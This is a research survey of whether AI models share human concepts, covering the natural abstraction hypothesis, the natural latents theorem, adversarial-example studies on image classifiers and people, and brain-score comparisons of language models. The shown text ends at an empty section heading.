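# Do AI systems represent the world as humans do? The evidence

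## What shared representations are, and why minds might converge on them

An AI model that names the animals in a photograph, or answers questions about them in fluent English, may not sort the world into cats, dogs and cars as people do. Most people assume that it does. That inference is usually safe between people, because they have similar brains, senses and childhoods, but an AI model has a different construction and history. It is a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted, over many examples, until the outputs were right, and more than one way of dividing up the inputs can produce right outputs.

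Whether the inference holds matters to anyone who looks inside a model to work out what it is computing, because this is far easier if people already have words for what they find there. It also matters for giving models goals, because an instruction such as "do not injure anyone" will guide a model as its writers intended only if the model has something close to their concept of injury.

### Three ways of being alike

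A representation is the internal state by which a system encodes an input. In a brain, it is a pattern of activity across neurons. In an AI model, it is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that the model computes from a picture or a word on the way to its output. A single number in the list need not mean anything by itself. Two models trained on the same pictures from different random starting settings will generally produce different lists for the same cat, so researchers can't tell whether the models represent it similarly by comparing the lists entry by entry.

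"Like humans" can mean several things. A model may give the same answers as people, such as calling a cat a cat. It may have the same similarity structure, which is the pattern of which items a system treats as close together or far apart. For most people, a cat is near a dog and far from a car. Or it may rely on the same features, the properties of the input that lead to the answer, such as the cat's ears and whiskers rather than the sofa it is lying on.

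A model can group things as people do without using the same features. Suppose that in some collection of photographs every animal stands on grass and every car on tarmac. A model that responded only to the ground would tell animals from cars perfectly. It would also place cat close to dog and both far from car, as people do. But it would use none of the features people use, so it would classify a photograph of a cat on tarmac as a car.

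A standard tool for comparing similarity structures is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. The researcher picks a set of items and records, for each system, how similar it treats every pair. People can simply rate the pairs. For a model, the researcher calculates a similarity from the two lists of numbers, for instance from the angle between them. The last step is to correlate the two sets of similarities. Here is a made-up case with three items:

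| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| dog–car | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cat–car | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both systems rank cat–dog as most similar, dog–car next and cat–car last, so the correlation between their rankings is a perfect 1. But cat–dog scores 0.7 higher than dog–car for people and only 0.2 higher for the model. An ordinary correlation, which takes some account of the size of the gaps, is about 0.98. A perfect rank correlation shows only that the order is the same. With three pairs, even that is weak evidence of similarity, because a random order would match one time in six. A hundred items would give 4,950 pairs and a far more demanding test.

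RSA uses only the relations between items, so it can compare systems as different as a brain and a language model. For the same reason, it can't show how each system arrived at those relations, so the model that responded only to the ground would score well.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Why would anyone expect a machine to end up with human concepts in the first place? One answer is that the concepts are not especially human. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis: the world favours certain high-level concepts, so that many kinds of mind will learn them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split it into three claims:

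- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters, to be tested on realistic simulations, and hoped to prove theorems about convergence.

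A gas in a box is the model case for why minds might converge on the same concepts. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a minute error will soon have no idea what any particular molecule is doing. The collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and the temperature follows from the energy and the number. Only those few quantities remain useful for predicting the gas. Wentworth (2025) stresses in *The Plan* that this is a fact about gases, and that it is the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Anything that needs to predict gases therefore has reason to form a concept like temperature.

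The hypothesis supposes that trees and chairs, though not gases in equilibrium, resemble them in the relevant respects. Part of the case for this comes from how children learn words. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth calculates that there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible rules for sorting million-bit images into "apple" and "not apple", and that finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must rule out almost all the possible meanings of a word before they hear it.

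That is a good argument that people share strong expectations about what counts as a thing. But it doesn't show whether those expectations come from the world or from the human brain, and a machine would arrive at the same ones only if they come from the world. In *Natural Abstractions*, a partly sympathetic review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) therefore rate similarities between human minds as weak evidence about minds in general.

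Their review also brings out a claim that the three-way split leaves implicit, which is that the natural concepts form a roughly discrete set. The hypothesis requires this because minds could otherwise settle anywhere along a continuum. One mind might track a rotating gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks one of the infinitely many weighted mixtures of the two. They might then hold much the same information and still have no concept in common. The concepts don't need sharp edges, however. Asked about whales, which people once counted as fish, Wentworth told AXRP that a whale sits at the boundary of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster, and that both clusters can still be perfectly well defined.

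### Natural latents and the translation theorem

The most exact result so far is about translation between minds. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be expressed in another agent's terms, even if it knows almost nothing about how the other agent thinks.

They represent a concept as a latent variable, which is a quantity that we don't observe directly but that a model of the world uses to explain what we do observe. A coin's bias is an example, because we see only the flips. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable things, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

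**Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy.** Each observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature very precisely, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no information about the motion in the other.

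Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with quite different latent variables. Suppose also that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half can be shown by contradiction. Suppose Bob knows the value of his own latent but is still unsure of Alice's. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ would each give him the value of Alice's latent, and the two values would agree. Bob could then learn something new about X₂ from X₁. But his latent mediates between them, so once he knows its value, X₁ gives him no further information about X₂. Bob therefore can't be unsure of Alice's latent if he knows his own.

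The "only if" half follows from Bob's freedom to choose his latent variable. He could use X₁ itself, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by being told X₁ again. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must therefore be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

Real concepts meet such conditions only roughly, so it matters that the result survives small errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main step of the proof with a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, because the same side nearly always comes up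 more often in both batches. The batches differ only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6 per cent. Averaged over all biases, someone who has seen the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). The theorem's error bound is twice that, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058.

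The median is not a natural latent. Even if Carol knows that most flips were heads, the two batches are not independent, since 900 heads in one would still lead her to expect about 900 in the other. The bias is a better candidate, because each batch gives a good estimate of it and the batches are independent once it is known.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is short and the result is clean. It supports a good deal less than the hypothesis that prompted it.

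The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may differ about everything else. It allows for error only in the mediation and redundancy conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a person and a network that expect different things from the same scene.

They also have to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and whether information is redundant can depend on that division. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this problem two years earlier, against previous versions of the theory. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each reveals which side both are on, so describing them by their two positions gives redundant information. The redundancy disappears if they are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. Wentworth replied that the universe is local,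 with causes acting on their neighbours, and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide it. One of the reviewers was not persuaded, since a centre of mass seems a reasonable thing to describe. The 2025 theorem does not resolve the dispute, because it assumes a shared division.

A natural latent also does not always exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be determined with certainty from either of two observations and accounts for the whole connection between them. The heights of two sisters, for example, have no exact natural latent. Shared genes and a shared upbringing link them, but neither height alone reveals the genes or the upbringing. Wentworth told AXRP that his framework at the time did not handle mathematical concepts at all, though a mathematical group is a very natural abstraction.

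Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares the programme's ambition, pressed this question of existence in 2023. One of his complaints was that a central theorem of the time worked only with infinitely many variables, whereas people form a concept such as "window" from a finite number of windows. The 2025 result largely addresses that complaint, since it needs just two observables and comes with error bounds. His other complaint was that the mathematics assumed a compact summary exists, when what needs explaining is why the world so often permits one. Wentworth conceded at the time that this was a "great big gap", and the gap remains. The theorem gives the condition for a natural latent to exist and describes what follows if one does, but it doesn't explain why trees and windows should meet that condition, for which there are only intuition and examples.

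The largest gap is that Alice's concept can be a function of Bob's latent variable without being a concept Bob has. Bob may use the raw observation X₁ as his latent variable, and Alice's concept is then a function of it only in the sense that the colour of a bicycle is a function of the pixels in a photograph of it. The theorem would hold even for a mind that had formed no concepts. Similarly, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that when people hope AI systems will share human concepts, they mean that the concepts will be recognisable and fairly easy to translate, and that this cannot be stated in a theory that deals only in quantities of information. Wentworth agreed entirely, and said this was the main thing he was then working on.

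Wentworth expects training to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the network's own settings shift a little, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee this, he told the podcast AXRP, because a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. Wentworth and Lorell add that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two observations, so a system with limited room to pass information along will tend to carry it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across them, so a system that must cope with unreliable inputs will tend to track it. They offer this argument as intuition. As evidence, they cite work suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. No theorem yet shows that a training process produces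 natural latents.

In the theorem above, the observations fix the value of a natural latent. An older, looser definition let the latent keep some randomness of its own, which gave weaker guarantees but covered more cases. When Wentworth and Lorell published the stricter version, they believed they had proved that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, which would make the stricter definition just as general. They later withdrew this claim in an update to their post *Natural Latents* because the proof had a "fatal flaw", and the problem is still open. The translation theorem does not depend on that proof, but the stricter definition may leave out cases that the looser one would have covered.

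### Whether the kind of mind matters

A more basic objection is that shared concepts come from shared circumstances. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues this with an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Two agents see the same grid, can flip the same pixels and have the same small memory, but one scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, while the other scores points for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. The first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", the second will form "middle" and "rim", and neither has any use for the other's. Differences in senses or memory would have similar effects. The essay argues that if goals, senses and memory must all match before concepts do, very little is left of the claim that a wide variety of minds would converge on the same concepts.

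In a reply beneath the essay, a defender of the hypothesis concedes that narrow or weak agents may each pick up a different subset of the natural concepts. The hypothesis predicts wide agreement only among agents with general abilities, in environments that reward those abilities. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, for example, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender also accepts that one of the clearest ways for the hypothesis to be false would be if capable, general agents with different goals failed to converge. This is a fair answer, but it means that a mismatch between people and a simple image classifier counts only weakly against the hypothesis, and the decisive tests have to wait for more general systems.

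Concepts about human minds are a harder case than pixels. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural for humans and much less so for an AI, because they depend on how a mind is built. Soares goes further, guessing that once the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many of them, and which ones a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and objectives.

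Wentworth's hypothesis does not require every human concept to be natural. He told AXRP that people may have missed the natural abstraction in some cases, and that the sign would be a word that confuses everyone who uses it. In an earlier exchange, he gave a probability of at least 85 per cent to the hypothesis being true and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, being natural abstractions. He was much less sure about human values themselves, and the differences between cultures inclined him to think that they are not. This distinction also bears on humour. An AI that has to predict people would still have some reason to model what they find funny, but neither the gas example nor the theorem helps to settle whether it would categorise humour as people do.

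*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more modest view. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water, but they could evolve those shapes only because both inherited a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look nothing like either. Similarly, learners that are alike and face similar pressures may reach similar concepts, but a change in design or training could break the agreement. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker claim just as well, because agreement between similar systems does not show that the world caused it. This seems right, so the useful comparisons are between very different systems.

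In *The Plan*, Wentworth separates the study of physical systems, which asks why certain summaries suit them, from the study of minds, which asks how a trained network comes to hold such summaries and in what form. Natural latents belong to the first. They specify what information has to pass between parts of the world but provide much less detail about how to represent it. He describes the study of minds as "much more wide open". He would like to see an experiment that trains networks of several designs on images or video of real physical systems, works out how each one encodes what it has seen, and looks for agreement.

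## Adversarial examples: small changes that fool machines more than people

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the same features as people by altering a photograph slightly and comparing how the model's and people's answers change. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it, usually by a change too small for people to notice.

### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. They altered the photographs until AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. The changes averaged less than 1 per cent of the range from black to white, and people could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals.

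Let x be an image, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. For a chosen wrong label l, the problem is to find the change r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The task is to find the smallest change that makes the network answer l and still leaves a valid image. Researchers generally can't solve this exactly, so they search in small steps. Anyone who has the network's internal settings can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the wrong label more likely, then adjust all the pixels accordingly and repeat.

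Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size left none correctly classified.

More surprisingly, the same altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network on each. When they somewhat enlarged the changes designed to fool the first network, the second misclassified 43 per cent of the altered images, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. Because the networks shared no training images, the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that such results suggest these classifiers are "not learning the true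 underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation, which is that the changes alter patterns that really are good evidence of the label. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image, such as a measure of how furry its contents look. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

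E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test, because a tiny change can reverse it. The shape of a cat's ears should be robust, since imperceptible changes to the pixels won't remove them, but a faint pattern in the fur might not be.

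Their central experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer, ships and trucks.

1. Train a network on the ordinary photographs.
2. Pick a new class for each training photograph and alter the photograph slightly, so that the network assigns it to that class. The network might now label a picture of a cat "deer".
3. Relabel the altered picture with the new class. To a person, it is a picture of a cat with the wrong label.
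4. Train a new network on these pictures and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 |
| Altered pictures, new class picked at random | 63.3 |
| Altered pictures, same new class for every picture of an old class | 43.7 |

The new network scored 63.3 per cent on ordinary photographs, where guessing would score 10 per cent. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing that applied to ordinary photographs and would have done no better than guessing. Whatever pushed the first network towards "deer" must therefore also be common in real photographs of deer.

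The version with a fixed new class is a stricter test. Every cat has the label "deer", every deer "dog", and so on. A network that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero, so the 43.7 per cent must come from patterns that people don't use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, confirmed that the fixed version is better evidence. A simple classifier restricted to ten robust features scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random version, so some robust features had leaked into the changes. After training on the fixed version, it scored 6.8 per cent, below chance.

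The experiment also suggests that adversarial examples carry over between networks because networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. Networks can therefore agree with one another because they share features that people don't use.

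### Bugs and shortcuts

Some adversarial examples are plain bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs. These changes fooled their target 98.6 per cent of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Changes made in the standard way fooled the fresh network 52.1 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new changes, the network trained on them learned nothing useful and scored 2.5 per cent on ordinary photographs.

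Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. A network without them could still learn non-robust features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, as their explanation predicts. The reply is convincing, and the relabelling result stands.

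It is less clear how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and by three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79 per cent of the accuracy of networks trained by the same method on ordinary photographs, whichever method was used. For non-robust features, the figure was only 31 per cent under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

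That is somewhat encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the features that many kinds of learner can use are the ones that survive small changes. But Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from a network trained with labels. Networks trained in other ways may have non-robust features of their own.

### How much a network counts as a cat

An adversarial example shows that a network mislabels one image close to a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked which of all possible images a network confidently assigns to a class.

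A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The researchers started from random static and adjusted the pixels until a network gave "cat", say, a probability above 90 per cent. They repeated this many times to collect a sample of what the network counts as a cat, then measured how many directions the sample spread out in. Their main measure was the participation ratio:

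d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the sample along one of D perpendicular directions. If all the variation lies along one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in every direction, d is D.

For a standard network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The images that the network classified as cats looked like static.

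This suggests a geometric reason for adversarial examples. If the images that a network counts as cats extend through nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them, and a small change will turn it into an image the network counts as a cat. The problem also occurs with larger pictures and in models trained without fixed labels. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the set of images matching "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the set matching a string of random letters had about as many.

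If the geometric account is right, networks that resist adversarial changes should have lower-dimensional classes. The usual way to make a network resistant is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, class dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs.

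In a few cases the samples began to look recognisable. One network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. A network with 60 per cent robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, and one with 43 per cent produced nothing that people could recognise.

The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about machines. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs, but people would also call many other images cats, including drawings and photographs with added static. Faint static can shift a photograph in any of the 3,072 directions and leave it a picture of a cat, so the human category is larger than the photographs suggest, though Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how much larger. The true gap may be smaller than their numbers imply, but people don't see a cat in pure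 static.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced similar images by making large, obvious changes to photographs that did not change a network's answer. The network still classified 100 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after they had become coloured noise, while a separately trained network got only 49 per cent right. Borji used the second network as a stand-in for people and tested only five people, so the size of the gap between networks and people remains uncertain. Adversarial training did not change how often the attack worked, so a network can evidently resist small changes and still accept images that people would place far outside the category.

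### How people respond to altered images

Adversarial changes can sometimes fool people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a filter to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring in the human eye, then designed changes to fool all ten at once. The changes were small but visible, at 32 brightness levels out of 255. The researchers showed 38 people each image for about 70 milliseconds, followed by bursts of static, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

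In one condition, the picture matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People were still more likely than chance to choose the class that the change favoured. When one answer was right, they made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same changes upside down, so a general loss of image quality can't explain the whole effect. With unlimited time, the images generally did not fool people.

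*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports on an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The altered images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control, a moderate standardised effect of 0.66.

They then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In the most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They tended to pick the first when asked which looked more like a cat and the second when asked which looked more like a truck, so they weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture. Across three side-by-side experiments, people followed the alteration, on average, about 3 to 7 points more often than the 50 per cent expected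 by chance. With the smallest changes, they followed it on 52 per cent of trials, a real effect but only 2 points above chance. A network that had played no part in designing the changes followed it on 85.3 per cent, about 35 points above chance.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports much higher agreement, though mostly with a different kind of image. Its first experiment used 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A random label can be easy to rule out, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel", the share of patterns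 on which people tended to side with the network fell from 94 to 71 per cent.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak and highly variable. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers, agreement dropped to near chance. The 74 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether people and networks use the same features.

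In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits on the border between two classes, for example by making one network answer "3" and another "7". They collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. On close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits, though this includes images that nearly everyone read the same way. The result shows that networks and people confuse some of the same shapes, but not that people respond to imperceptible patterns, because the digits are visibly odd. One network's uncertainty about an image had a correlation of only 0.08 with people's disagreement over it. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

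Wei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues (2024), in which small changes designed with standard networks did not affect people, but those designed with robust networks strongly disrupted their perception. This result would be expected if robust networks rely more on the features that people use.

### From features to concepts

The evidence is fairly clear that standard image classifiers rely heavily on patterns that barely affect people. They therefore differ from humans in the features they use, even when their answers match. Adversarial training narrows this difference but does not remove it.

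The comparison favours people in one respect, because an attacker can calculate the most damaging change for a network but not for a brain. Experiments have instead tested whether changes designed for networks also fool people. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to changes designed for them. Nobody knows how robust human vision would be against an attacker with full access to it.

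Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's conclusion about concepts is harder to support. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash and a laboratory from a blood test, yet both can identify the same disease. Similarly, a network that detects cats from faint patterns could group ordinary photographs much as people do. Adversarial tests find where the network's evidence fails, but they don't examine how it groups ordinary photographs. Those failures matter a great deal if someone is attacking the network, or if the faint patterns stop accompanying cats. Most of these experiments also tested narrow image classifiers, so they are only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

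## Comparing AI models with human brains and human judgments

To see how a model organises ordinary inputs, researchers test whether its representations predict recordings of human brain activity, or they ask people which things are alike and check whether the model groups them similarly.

### How to compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's representations predict people's brain responses to the same inputs. Language research mainly uses two kinds of recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually in epilepsy patients who already have them for medical reasons.

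Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, computed the score in five steps:

1. Record people's brain activity while they read or hear sentences. Give the model the same sentences and save its representations.
2. Using some of the sentences, fit a linear map from the representation to the response at each voxel or electrode. If the representation is the list x₁, …, xₙ, the predicted response is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the fitting chooses the weights w.
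3. Use these weights to predict the responses to the held-out sentences, which played no part in the fitting.
4. Correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones.
5. Divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, then average over locations and people.

The ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. Two recordings of the same person reading the same sentence will differ, and no model can predict the random part of that difference. For the main fMRI recordings the ceiling was 0.32, so a model that reached it would get a perfect score but account for only about 10 per cent of the variance in the recordings.

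A high score shows that a model's representations contain information related to the brain's response, but not that the model and the brain compute that information in the same way. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to longer sentences. Any model whose internal values grow with sentence length will predict that region's activity, even if it represents nothing about what the sentences mean. The linear map makes this more likely because it can be fitted to use only the values that help predict the response.

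### The 2021 result

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings: fMRI of people reading short passages, ECoG of people reading separate sentences word by word, and fMRI of people listening to stories about five minutes long. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT2-XL from 2019, accounted for close to 100 per cent of the predictable signal in both reading sets and 32 per cent in the story set. Earlier models had typically accounted for 30 to 50 per cent at most.

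Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not linked to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked 50 people to guess each word of a podcast transcript from the words before it. People tended to find a word easier to guess when GPT-2 gave it a higher probability (a correlation of 0.79), and the most common human guess matched GPT-2's top guess 49 per cent of the time. In nine patients who simply listened to the podcast, brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before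 it began. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share some computational principles, though they accepted that the internal mechanisms differ.

Schrimpf and colleagues also scored untrained models, whose internal settings were still random. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling. The researchers suggested that the network's design might already be somewhat brain-like, much as evolution may have prepared the human brain for language. But an untrained network has no concept of a cat or a car, so if it can reach half the ceiling, the score must partly measure something other than shared concepts.

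### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings to find out what that something was.

Part of the answer was that earlier studies had picked their held-out sentences at random. Brain recordings change slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the sentences mean. With a random split, the sentences used for fitting often include neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage, and a predictor can do well just by linking the test sentence to those neighbours. To show this, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only which passage each sentence came from and which sentences were close together in time. It scored higher than GPT2-XL on the passages. It also accounted for 82 per cent of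 the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other.

They then held out whole passages or stories instead. On the stories, GPT2-XL now did no better than chance. On the passages, it still explained 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in the scans, with no allowance for noise. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of this they could account for with simpler features, adding them one at a time:

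| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 (%) | Experiment 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| + fixed word vectors | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| + separate vectors for each sense of a word | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| + sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

For the untrained network, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted by themselves for 98 per cent in the first experiment and 100 per cent in the second. This explains the puzzling 2021 result, since even a random network contains some information about both.

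A fixed word vector is a list of numbers that reflects a word's general meaning and stays the same in every sentence. For the trained network, adding these vectors raised the share from 39 to 81 per cent in the first experiment, so much of the match came from the meanings of individual words. This weakens the claim that brains and models process sentences in the same way, but there is still some evidence that they represent word meanings similarly.

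Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues ran a wider analysis in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and again found that word position and word rate fully accounted for the scores of untrained models and did about as well as trained models.

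*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different recordings, fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, in largely overlapping regions. The pattern hardly changed from layer to layer, although different layers should predict different regions best if they correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. Representations that took account of context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, though they added some information that the fixed vectors lacked. How improbable each word was under the model also did not explain which layers scored best, which counts against word prediction as the main reason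 for the match. Yang and colleagues attribute the scores to structure, such as word meanings, that persists through the model's layers.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlations between models and brains were specific to models trained on human language. This would be surprising if length and position fully explained the correlations.

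The most sceptical result, also from May 2026, comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026). Jia required a model to predict brain activity, to beat strict controls (such as random numbers and the model's own representations shifted out of step with the words), and to reproduce the pattern of similarities found between one brain recording and another. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, and Jia classed every apparent match as explained by the controls.

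This result is weak evidence that no match exists, and Jia does not present it as a general verdict on language models. Of the 414 tests of prediction, 378 used a single dataset, and few independent participants and recording sessions remained by the final stage. Only 35 of the 414 tests gave a positive correlation even before the controls, so the analysis mostly did not reproduce the effect it was meant to explain. In one of the three main datasets, even another person's brain failed the similarity test when substituted for the model.

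### Removing the match

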